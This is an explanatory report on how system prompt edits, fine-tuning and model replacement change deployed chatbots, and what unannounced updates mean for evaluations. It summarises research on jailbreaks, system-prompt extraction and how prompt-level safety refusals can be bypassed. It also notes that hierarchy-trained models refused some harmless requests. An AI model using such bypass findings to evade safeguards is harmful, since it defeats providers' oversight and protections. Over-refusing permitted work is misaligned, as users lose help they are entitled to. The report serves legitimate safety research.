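# System prompt edits and retraining: how each changes a deployed AI model, and what unannounced updates do to evaluations

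## What a system prompt is, and the other ways a provider can change a deployed model

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. The company that runs a chatbot writes one for its own app, and a developer who builds a product on another company's model writes one for that product. It usually gives the assistant a name, lists the tools it can use, and sets rules about tone, format and refusals. Users rarely see it. Because it is ordinary text, the provider can rewrite it in minutes, and new conversations will use the new version.

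The provider can also change the model itself. A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets the weights, and further training changes them. The provider can also replace the model with a different one. These changes can look the same from the outside, because the chatbot keeps its name and begins to answer differently. They differ in how many people they reach, what they cost, how the provider can reverse them, and which earlier test results still describe the product.

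### How the prompt enters the computation

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the input to a model as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Software converts the list into one sequence of tokens, which are units the size of a word or part of a word. An appendix to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models whose weights anyone can download, shows an example. It begins with a system message that gives an identity, a date and a knowledge cutoff. Next comes a developer message containing an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of a weather tool, followed by the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. Special markers separate the messages. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text.

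The instructions therefore travel in the same stream as everything else. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt, x for the conversation so far and y for the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) × p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

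where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. The system prompt appears in every factor. A prompt edit replaces s and leaves θ alone; training replaces θ.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A user pastes in a business plan and asks for an opinion, and the model can only praise the plan or state its main flaw. The provider's edit adds one sentence to the system prompt, asking for the main flaw first. The retraining rewards frank replies. The table gives the probability of praise.

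| Probability of praise | No system prompt | Old prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Retrained weights | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The app's figure starts at 0.70. Adding a sentence to its prompt lowers the figure to 0.20, and deleting that sentence restores it to exactly 0.70. A developer who sends the same question to the same weights without the app's prompt gets 0.60 both before and after the edit. Retraining changes all three columns. The app's figure drops to 0.35 and the developer's to 0.30, although nobody edited a prompt.

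Prompt edits and retraining also interact. The added sentence cuts praise by 50 percentage points on the old weights but only 20 on the new ones, so a provider cannot assume that a prompt will have the same effect on the next model. For developers switching models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* guide advises starting with the smallest prompt that still does the job and tuning it again on examples, rather than keeping every old instruction.

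### Where the prompt gets its authority

The formula doesn't rank s above x. If a system prompt forbids something and the user demands it, only the model's weights determine which instruction prevails. Early chat models often gave both the same priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, and proposed training models to rank system prompts above user messages.

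For instructions that agree with each other, they split a composite request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63% on their measure. Its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around safety training, rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

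Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Take the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool) and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. A user's request for an answer in Spanish still applies because it only narrows the set of permissible replies, but a request for the PIN does not, because no reply could satisfy both it and the system message.

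Real models only approximate this rule, and how closely depends on training. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini further on conflicting instructions that a second model wrote to make it fail. On a separate test, the rate at which it followed developer instructions over conflicting user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The rate for system over user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the rate for system over developer instructions stayed at 0.86. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the training cut unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%. The retrained model did slightly worse in general chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. The experiment is direct evidence that a model's weights determine how strongly a prompt affects its behavior.

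Models with the same message roles can differ in how reliably they follow the system message over the user's. OpenAI tested whether a user could make a model say "access granted" against the system message. Its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780, and its hosted model o4-mini scored 0.917. OpenAI warned that developers may be less able to use the system message to prevent jailbreaks on the open model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary between roles brittle, though the evaluations it cites for this date from 2024 and 2025.

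OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Model Spec's "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions on serious harm and which no system message can override, even one written by OpenAI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions of the text.

OpenAI uses "system" only for its own messages and calls the messages its API customers write "developer" messages. Most other writing uses "system prompt" for both, as do the following sections.

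### The layers of a deployed system

The weights and the prompt are two of several layers. Pre-training comes first, when the network learns to predict text from a very large collection (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss) and picks up most of its knowledge. For gpt-oss-120b this took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about twelve weeks if a thousand of them ran continuously. The text collection also determines the date when the model's knowledge stops, which is June 2024 for gpt-oss.

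Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the process. OpenAI first trains a pre-trained base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape the model's character. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, each with new post-training.

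Fine-tuning uses the same methods on a smaller scale to train an existing model on a chosen, usually narrower dataset, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5-Mini. There is no sharp line between a large fine-tuning run and a new round of post-training.

The system prompt is the first layer that a provider can change without changing the model's weights. It is part of what engineers call the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and settings. One of those settings is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes out for itself before it answers. For gpt-oss, reasoning effort is a line in the system prompt, and post-training taught the models to respond to it. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, so a score for this model is hard to interpret without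 the effort level.

Providers change such defaults in running products. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long for replies. Users soon complained that the product had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The API was unaffected.

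Sampling settings control how software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature, T. For two replies of one token each, the software raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 in the example above become 0.84 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the software picks the more likely reply almost every time.

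Some layers sit outside the model altogether:

- Safety classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests or replies and can block them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a survey of what nine AI providers and seven hosting companies disclose, note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. The same GPT-5 model therefore behaves differently on the two services.
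- Routing software decides which model or configuration handles a request. No provider in that survey reported the route in its API responses.
- Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Lower precision saves memory and can alter replies. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights at 4.25 bits each. Together AI, a hosting company, states the precision at which it runs the larger model, while its competitor Groq does not.

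A full description of a deployed model must therefore cover the weights, the instructions and the serving software. The table compares the three changes that matter most for the rest of this report. Its time estimates are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Prompt edit | Fine-tuning | Base-model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it alters | The instructions s | The weights θ, starting from the existing ones | The whole network, followed by new post-training |
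| Who is affected | Users of the product that carries the prompt | Everyone whose requests reach the new weights, through an app or the API | The same, plus developers who must rework their prompts |
| Time and cost | Minutes to hours; almost no computing | Hours to weeks; data, computing and fresh tests | Months; up to millions of chip-hours |
| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Put the stored old weights back into service | Put the old model back, if the provider still has capacity for it |
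| What an outsider sees | The new text, if the provider publishes it; otherwise only different replies | A new version identifier, if there is one; otherwise only different replies | Usually a new name and an announcement |

OpenAI used two of these remedies on the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that Sunday night to soften the behaviour, and on Monday began to restore the previous weights. Restoring them took around 24 hours, even though they needed no training. OpenAI explained that it had to keep the service stable.

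### What real system prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) is the largest study of actual prompts. It merged four community collections into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 without near-duplicates, and used a simple program to sort each paragraph by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures: which functions the model can call, in what format, and how to edit files. Formatting and style accounted for 12.4%, memory and context for 7.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. Prompts for programming agents and other autonomous agents were more than 80% tool instructions.

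The most forceful language follows the same pattern. Among 4,725 lines with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. The researchers also found language asking for brevity alongside language asking for thoroughness in 286 of the files, so a new instruction about length is often added to a prompt that already contains conflicting ones.

Most of this material comes from leaks or from users' reconstructions, and nobody can confirm that a given file is complete or was ever in use. Only 31 files are official, all published by Anthropic. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of these Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models. In four of the pairs, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the official text, measured in matching five-word runs, which is evidence that the leaks are genuine. In the fifth, the figure was only 38%. The published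 prompts alone would give a skewed idea of the whole, because the leaked files were much longer (20,215 words on average against 3,080) and had a different mix of content. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the published text but 8.9% of the leaked text, while tool instructions made up 17.1% of the published text and 57.2% of the leaked text.

The percentages deserve some caution because the sorting program was right 73% of the time in a check of 48 paragraphs. It sorted four of six correctly in both the tool and safety categories. Word count is also a poor guide to influence, as Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge. One sentence can settle a policy question that thousands of words about file formats don't address.

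Some of the remaining text supplies facts that the model did not learn in training. The prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows these prompts closely, explains that the model would otherwise deny this because its training data ended too early. Claude 4.7 had later training data, and the line was gone from its prompt. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, contains a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 under US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, Claude has no other source of information about these events. A provider can add such a fact to the prompt the day after the event, and later training can make the line unnecessary.

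### App and API, alias and snapshot

Most people use a model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Developers and most evaluators query it from their own software through a programming interface (API), where the app's system prompt is normally absent. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the Claude API, and the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, another of its agent products.

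An API query may also contain hidden instructions, even if the evaluator leaves the system prompt blank. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests, and developers may not know about them.

API users choose a model by name, using either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version with an identifier that should never point to anything else. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to newer snapshots, so only a snapshot pins θ in the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and recommended specific versions for products that need consistent behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented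 releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its snapshot identifiers, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an older alias but is fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises constant weights for each identifier but notes that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. The company names these changes as the most likely cause when a stable model starts to act differently.

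Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to behaviour or to the system that the provider does not publicly tie to a specific named version and an effective date. The change can be in any layer, so an unannounced adjustment to a safety classifier qualifies even though the model's weights stay the same. A complete retraining does not qualify if the provider gives it a new version number and a dated notice. An update can be silent even if the provider did not intend to hide it. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update of GPT-4o in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. That update probably counts as silent, since the product was called GPT-4o before and after it.

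## Four views of how much a prompt edit counts

Rewriting a system prompt changes the product but not the model's weights, so people can reasonably disagree about whether "the model" has changed. Few argue the point directly, and their views mostly show in what they test, what they announce and what they blame when something goes wrong. Four views recur, and people at one company can hold several of them at about the same time.

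### The model is its weights

On this view, a system prompt is product configuration, like a setting in an app. People assume this more often than they argue for it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studied how AI systems respond when someone with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek help. It tested 17 models from eight companies, which it called chatbots, all through an API with no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply. It described the results as each model's default behaviour. One of the 17 was the model that serves free ChatGPT users, but those users reach it through OpenAI's app, with whatever instructions the app adds.

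There are good reasons to test a model without a system prompt. One set of weights can serve many products, each with its own prompt, and nobody could test every pairing. Omitting the prompt puts every company's model under the same conditions, which other researchers can reproduce. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) rejects the API as a stand-in for consumer apps, but grants that it makes large studies cheaper and separates the model's behaviour from noise that an app may add. The weights also limit what any prompt can make the model do. If an evaluator has tried hundreds of prompts in search of a dangerous answer and found none, one more change of wording probably won't produce it.

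xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separated prompt from model in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company traced the fault to an update "upstream" of the bot and called it "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the news report *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. That is a claim about the cause of one fault. xAI did not claim that prompt changes are minor or need no testing, and it apologised for the product's behaviour all the same.

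The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use training compute as an indicative measure of whether someone has substantially modified a model, and a prompt edit requires no training. Abraham and Bucknall note that this guidance applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves many other changes unaddressed, though this doesn't mean that the Commission has declared those changes harmless.

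A provider that followed this view consistently would run its safety tests when the weights changed and report the results for each snapshot. It would give a prompt edit an ordinary product check and perhaps a line in the app's release notes. Anthropic's model identifiers already roughly fit this view, since they fix only the weights.

### The deployed system is the unit

People who use ChatGPT always interact with the model through a system prompt. In the notation of the previous section, a test of the app estimates p_θ(y | s, x) for one system prompt s. When the provider replaces s, the estimate no longer describes the product in service. In the earlier business-plan example, a report published the day before the edit would have been off by 50 percentage points after it.

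Abraham and Bucknall make this case with regulators in mind. They divide changes to a deployed system into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (prompts and the other software around the weights) and a surface layer (differences between a chatbot and its API, or a mid-session switch of models). They argue that current rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. A regulator can rely on a safety report only if someone can link the tested system to the one now in service, a link Abraham and Bucknall call a chain of custody.

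Kirgis and colleagues want researchers to study "the model-interface pair", meaning a named model as people reach it through a particular route, such as ChatGPT's website. Even if an app and its API share a model, as the company claims, the app's filters, prompt and memory of earlier chats can alter the replies. They therefore ask researchers to test under conditions close to real use, and companies to offer an API that reproduces the app as closely as possible. One of their examples is OpenAI's router, which moves sensitive conversations to a model that reasons at length before answering, a switch that outsiders cannot test at scale.

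Some lawmakers reason similarly. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked xAI what warning signs its evaluations had shown before the Grok release of 4 July 2025 and before a change on 14 May that xAI had blamed on an unauthorised modification of the prompt. The question presupposes that a company evaluates a prompt change before users see it, as it would a new release.

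If every prompt edit voided every earlier result, evaluators would have to repeat their tests after each edit, which can be laborious. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand, and they list the small number of conversations as a limitation. Prompts can also change within minutes, so published evaluations would rarely be current.

Abraham and Bucknall avoid that conclusion by matching the provider's duty to the size of the change. Under their proposal, a provider would log any change to a prompt or other component within a fixed period. It would update its documentation if replies to a large set of test questions drifted past a threshold. It would repeat the full evaluation only if abilities or refusals shifted substantially, or if a dangerous ability appeared for the first time. Someone must still test the model after each edit to learn which duty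 applies, so the scheme needs a quick routine test as well as an occasional thorough one. Abraham and Bucknall also anticipate that providers might tune their products to the routine test while behaviour drifted elsewhere, and they suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders a private set.

### Conduct that must last needs training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal processing of open models under different system prompts and concluded that a safety instruction is "read but not deeply acted upon". They attribute this to post-training, in which companies teach models to refuse by evaluating their output. In their account, this concentrates the tendency to refuse in a narrow part of the network and leaves the earlier layers, where the model represents what a request is about, largely unchanged. A system prompt that also tells the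 model to refuse acts on the same narrow part. It works for ordinary requests, but an attacker can bypass it by disturbing the earlier layers.

Usama and Chang therefore call for "deeper interventions". One is training that spreads the refusal objective across the whole network. The others, activation steering and representation engineering, act directly on the signals inside the model.

Usama and Chang's argument also counts against ordinary safety training. If post-training leaves refusals in a small part of the network, more training of the same kind would not help, so they recommend a different kind. They never call prompts stop-gaps, and they did not compare prompts with the alternatives they recommend. Their criticism applies only to safety instructions, since they found that prompts assigning a persona or a format reach much deeper.

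xAI itself put this view more bluntly. On 12 July 2025, the day the company apologized, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours working on the system prompt to keep Grok away from both political extremes. He blamed his failure on "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces. The same month, xAI's developers wrote in a comment beside an openly temporary instruction in Grok 4's system prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

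Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, also expected that a fix would probably require retraining, as Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports. She said so before xAI blamed the prompt, and she suspected an early release of a new model. Her remark is weak evidence about what prompts can do, but it shows how readily an expert suspects the weights first.

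A simpler argument for training is that it affects everyone who uses the weights. A prompt protects only the product that includes it, and anyone who downloads an open model can delete the prompt. This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

On this view, a provider should treat an emergency prompt edit as a temporary fix and consider the fault open until retrained weights pass the relevant tests, including tests by people trying to break the model and tests with the prompt removed. Usama and Chang do not discuss public notice, but their reasoning suggests that a provider announcing such an edit should also say that the underlying weakness remains.

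### Readable instructions are preferable where they suffice

An engineer can read a system prompt in a few minutes and see what its author wanted, which nobody can do with a model's billions of weights. Dingler (2026) builds on this difference in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* to argue that a prompt inside a product is software, and that companies should give it an owner, a change history, a written statement of what it must achieve, and tests that run at every change.

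Dingler's example is a prompt that summarises customer-support tickets and rates their urgency. The file lists it as version 7 and names the support-platform team as its owner. The ratings must match a written standard on at least 97% of 114 reference tickets, and version 7 must do no worse than version 6. If version 7 causes problems in service, the team can restore version 6; Dingler considers a prompt that nobody can roll back dangerous.

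Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders review it too. In February 2025, users reading Grok's open system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, replied that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out and that he was glad to keep the prompts open. When xAI edited the prompt again that July, it posted the new version on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Willison (2025) could identify the added sentence, whereas comparing two sets of weights would show only that many numbers had changed.

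Dingler wants a team to define the task, test both prompting and fine-tuning, and choose by quality, cost and speed. He does not rank prompting above fine-tuning, so the preference for text goes further than his own view. He also warns that prompts "look self-documenting while being anything but". A reader can see that a line forbids apologies without knowing why someone added it or what else it affects. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that after the July fault, xAI had to run experiments on its own prompt to find out which lines were responsible. Dingler thinks teams so often skip tests because every run costs money, while rewording a prompt costs almost nothing.

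Dingler advises the team that owns the prompt to run every edit against a fixed set of cases before release and to keep the previous version ready. Telling the public is a further step, but an easy one, because the provider can publish the old and new text side by side.

### Which views are compatible

Dingler's position is compatible with Abraham and Bucknall's. He treats everything that determines the model's input as part of the prompt, along with the sampling settings and the model's identity, and he would rerun the tests if any of these changed. In his worked example, agreement with the written standard falls from 97.4% to 91.2% when a newer model replaces the old one and the wording stays the same. A team that works this way already keeps most of the records that Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose, though who gets to see them is still in dispute.

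A provider can also combine readable prompts with deeper training. It can put tone, format and recent facts in the prompt and train refusals into the weights, or edit the prompt the day a fault appears and retrain later. OpenAI's research on ranking instructions, described in the previous section, combines the two by training models to follow their system prompts more reliably.

The sharpest conflict is over whether to test a model's weights or the deployed system, and it narrows once the purpose of the evaluation is clear. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is looking for the worst output that any prompt could draw out, so a result from a wide search over prompts should still hold after one product's prompt is edited. Evaluating how a chatbot answers suicidal users, however, requires knowing how a particular product ordinarily behaves. Results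 from testing without the system prompt apply to that product only if the prompt has little effect on such conversations, which those tests alone cannot establish.

A company that credits a prompt edit with fixing a serious fault cannot easily defend treating prompt edits as too minor to announce.

### Questions on which the views part

- Can a prompt edit change what a model is able to do, or only what it tends to do? Dingler describes prompting as a search within a fixed "reachable set" of behaviours, which fine-tuning can alter. If he is right, a thorough test of ability on the weights should outlast any prompt edit. The set is hard to pin down, because a language model gives almost every possible reply some tiny probability.
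- How firmly does an edit hold when users push against it? Usama and Chang expect little from safety instructions. xAI's explanation of the July fault implies that a few lines about tone can overpower a model's training.
- How far do the side effects spread, and can the provider undo them? Restoring old text is quick, but a sentence about tone may also affect how the model handles hate speech. Retraining can affect every product that uses the weights.
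- Which published evaluations still apply after an edit? Someone who identifies the model with its weights would keep them all. Kirgis and colleagues would want fresh tests of the product as people use it.
- Can anyone outside the company see what changed? A published prompt shows the wording of an edit but not its effect. An unpublished one leaves outsiders to infer both from the replies, much as they must after retraining.
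- What should oblige a provider to give notice? A rule based on training compute would miss every prompt edit, and one based on listed components would catch even a corrected typo. A rule based on measured behaviour comes closest to what users care about, but someone has to choose the tests and the threshold.

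## Can a prompt edit change what a model is able to do?

According to Dingler, a prompt selects among behaviours the weights already allow, while training can change what they allow. Test scores give a precise way to state the claim about prompts.

For a set of test questions, let A(θ, s) be the average probability of a correct reply under p_θ(y | s, x), and let A*(θ) be the highest value that any system prompt up to a given length can produce. Editing the prompt within that length can raise or lower A(θ, s), but it cannot raise it above A*(θ) or change A*(θ) itself. Training can change both A(θ, s) and A*(θ).

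This much is true by definition, but people disagree about how high the ceiling is, how far below it ordinary prompts fall, and whether anyone can find the prompt that reaches it. The test questions must also be new to the prompt's author, since a prompt that listed the answers would get a perfect score. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of sample questions must grow roughly in proportion to a prompt's length to guarantee that its score on them carries over to new questions.

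### What a prefix could not teach a small model

The best-known argument for a low ceiling concerns attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens it can see, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when someone puts a one-token prompt in front. The prompt takes a share α of the attention, and the other tokens divide the remaining 1 − α in the same proportions as before. If t was the old output and v is the vector that the prompt token contributes, then

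new output = αv + (1 − α)t.

Suppose an attention head gave one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.3. A prompt that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.3 and 0.15, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Training can change that ratio, while the prompt can only pull the output towards v.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers using prefix-tuning, which is similar to prompting but more powerful. An optimiser places vectors in front of the input at every layer, and these vectors don't have to correspond to words. Any text prompt is a special case of such a prefix. The table compares the results with those from training the weights.

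| New task | What the model had learned before | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort digits in descending order | Only ascending order | 0% | 85% |
| Do one of four tasks on demand | All four, with no cue as to which one to do | 90–98% | High |
| Sort in ascending order, then add one | Both steps, separately | 93% | Not reported |
| Replace each number by how often it occurs | Neither finding matches nor counting | 1% | 92% |

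The 92% came from LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices. A prefix with exactly as many adjustable numbers scored 0% on the same task. The prefix could therefore select one of the model's existing skills or combine two, but it couldn't add a missing one.

These results support the selection claim, with some reservations. An optimiser's failure to find a suitable prefix doesn't prove that none exists. The attention argument holds strictly only for the first layer, because a shift in that layer's output changes what the second layer compares. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes could alter attention in large language models significantly and still perform badly, so it rejects fixed attention as the reason. A model that has only sorted digits also has far fewer skills to combine than a commercial chatbot, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits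 apply to such a chatbot.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit without relying on attention. They treat a well-trained model as a Bayesian predictor, one that keeps a probability for every task it met in pre-training and updates these probabilities as it reads. After a prompt s, the probability of task τ is

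P(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) × P(τ).

If P(τ) is zero, no prompt can raise it.

Their experiments pre-trained the model on flips from coins of every possible bias. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for this data gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. A prompt of 19 heads and 79 tails makes that probability 20/100, so a text prompt can turn the model into a good predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

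Suppose someone picks at random between a 20% coin and an 80% coin, then flips the chosen one. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 80% one, so the right probability for another head is 0.80. The unprompted model gives 11/12, or 0.92. A prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails shifts the model strongly toward a fair coin, so after the same ten heads it gives only 61/112, or 0.54. In the experiments, training the weights could adapt the model optimally to this mixture, but no kind of prefix could, even though both coins had been in the training data. Genewein and colleagues add that for the largest models it is hard to say what counts as a new task, because nobody knows exactly what the pre-training covered.

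### Proofs that a prompted transformer can compute anything

Other theorems seem to contradict all this. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

The proof treats the prompt as a program for a simple machine with two infinite tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. The prompt lists the instructions, and the transformer carries them out one at a time, writing each step into its output and using that record to work out what the tapes now contain. Without these written steps, a transformer can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

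Qiu and colleagues built this transformer by hand to interpret such programs, and they assume exact arithmetic and as much output as the computation needs. They prove that there is a network such that, for every function, some prompt works. A provider needs to know whether some prompt makes its own trained network do a particular task, and the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also fits the selection claim, since the hand-built weights can already run any program and the prompt selects which one to run.

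*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper by Petrov's group, shows that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Here too the prefix consists of freely chosen vectors, which nobody can type into a system prompt. Genewein and colleagues used such vectors to make even untrained networks predict coin flips well, and *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends universality to networks with random weights. Since networks can have this property before any training, it is a poor guide to what a paragraph of English can do to a chatbot.

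Yu and colleagues study prompts made of ordinary tokens, like system prompts. They argue that for any given question, most 1,000-token answers have no 100-token prompt that reliably produces them, because there are far fewer such prompts than answers. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers using prompts of reasonable length, because the model's outputs on two different questions become more alike as the prompt gets longer.

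Two of their other theorems concern length. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades in the later part of the answer. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to different questions. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers. The lengths at which these problems appear depend on the model and may be well beyond normal use. Products with system prompts as long as the leaked ones described earlier still answer short questions sensibly.

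Their most practical result is that deciding whether a prompt exists that gets a given model to a given score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An evaluator who tries hundreds of prompts and never sees a dangerous ability has found a lower bound on A*(θ). The search gives some evidence that A*(θ) is low, but it can't prove it.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

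*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, shows that the effect of context on a layer is mathematically the same as a small change to that layer's weights. This seems to blur the distinction between prompting and training.

Consider one token. Without the context, the attention layer outputs a vector a. With the context, it outputs a + δ. The next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and gets W(a + δ). We want a matrix ΔW that produces the same result from a alone:

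(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), which requires ΔW a = Wδ.

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = Wδaᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying the matrix by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = ‖a‖² cancels the denominator. The formula needs a to be non-zero. The matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here aᵀ, so it has no effect on inputs at right angles to a.

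For example, suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 0.5). Then ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives (1, 0.5), which is the same result the original W gives for a + δ.

If a second token has a = (0, 1) and the context shifts it by the same δ, the correct output is (0, 1.5). The first token's patch gives (0, 1), as if there were no context. The second token needs its own patch, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5).

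A prompt isn't equivalent to training, which installs one ΔW that applies to every token of every conversation, whatever the prompt. The context's ΔW differs for each token and lasts only as long as the context is present. The computer never stores it, since it only redescribes the ordinary calculation. Someone writing a prompt also can't choose any ΔW they like, because δ comes from attention weights that the prompt can't alter. The formula holds for any prompt, and even for a network that has learned nothing, so it doesn't give a value for the ceiling A*(θ).

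Dherin and colleagues checked the identity on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the two calculations differed by about a millionth. They also fine-tuned a model on the same examples they had given it in context. Both methods reduced the error similarly, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions.

They then looked for a single fixed patch that would approximate the effect of the context for all inputs. In a one-layer model, a patch fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked well on 100 new ones. If this scales up, a provider could convert a prompt into an approximate weight change. The result would be a retrained model, and the provider could no longer undo the change by deleting a line of text.

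### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

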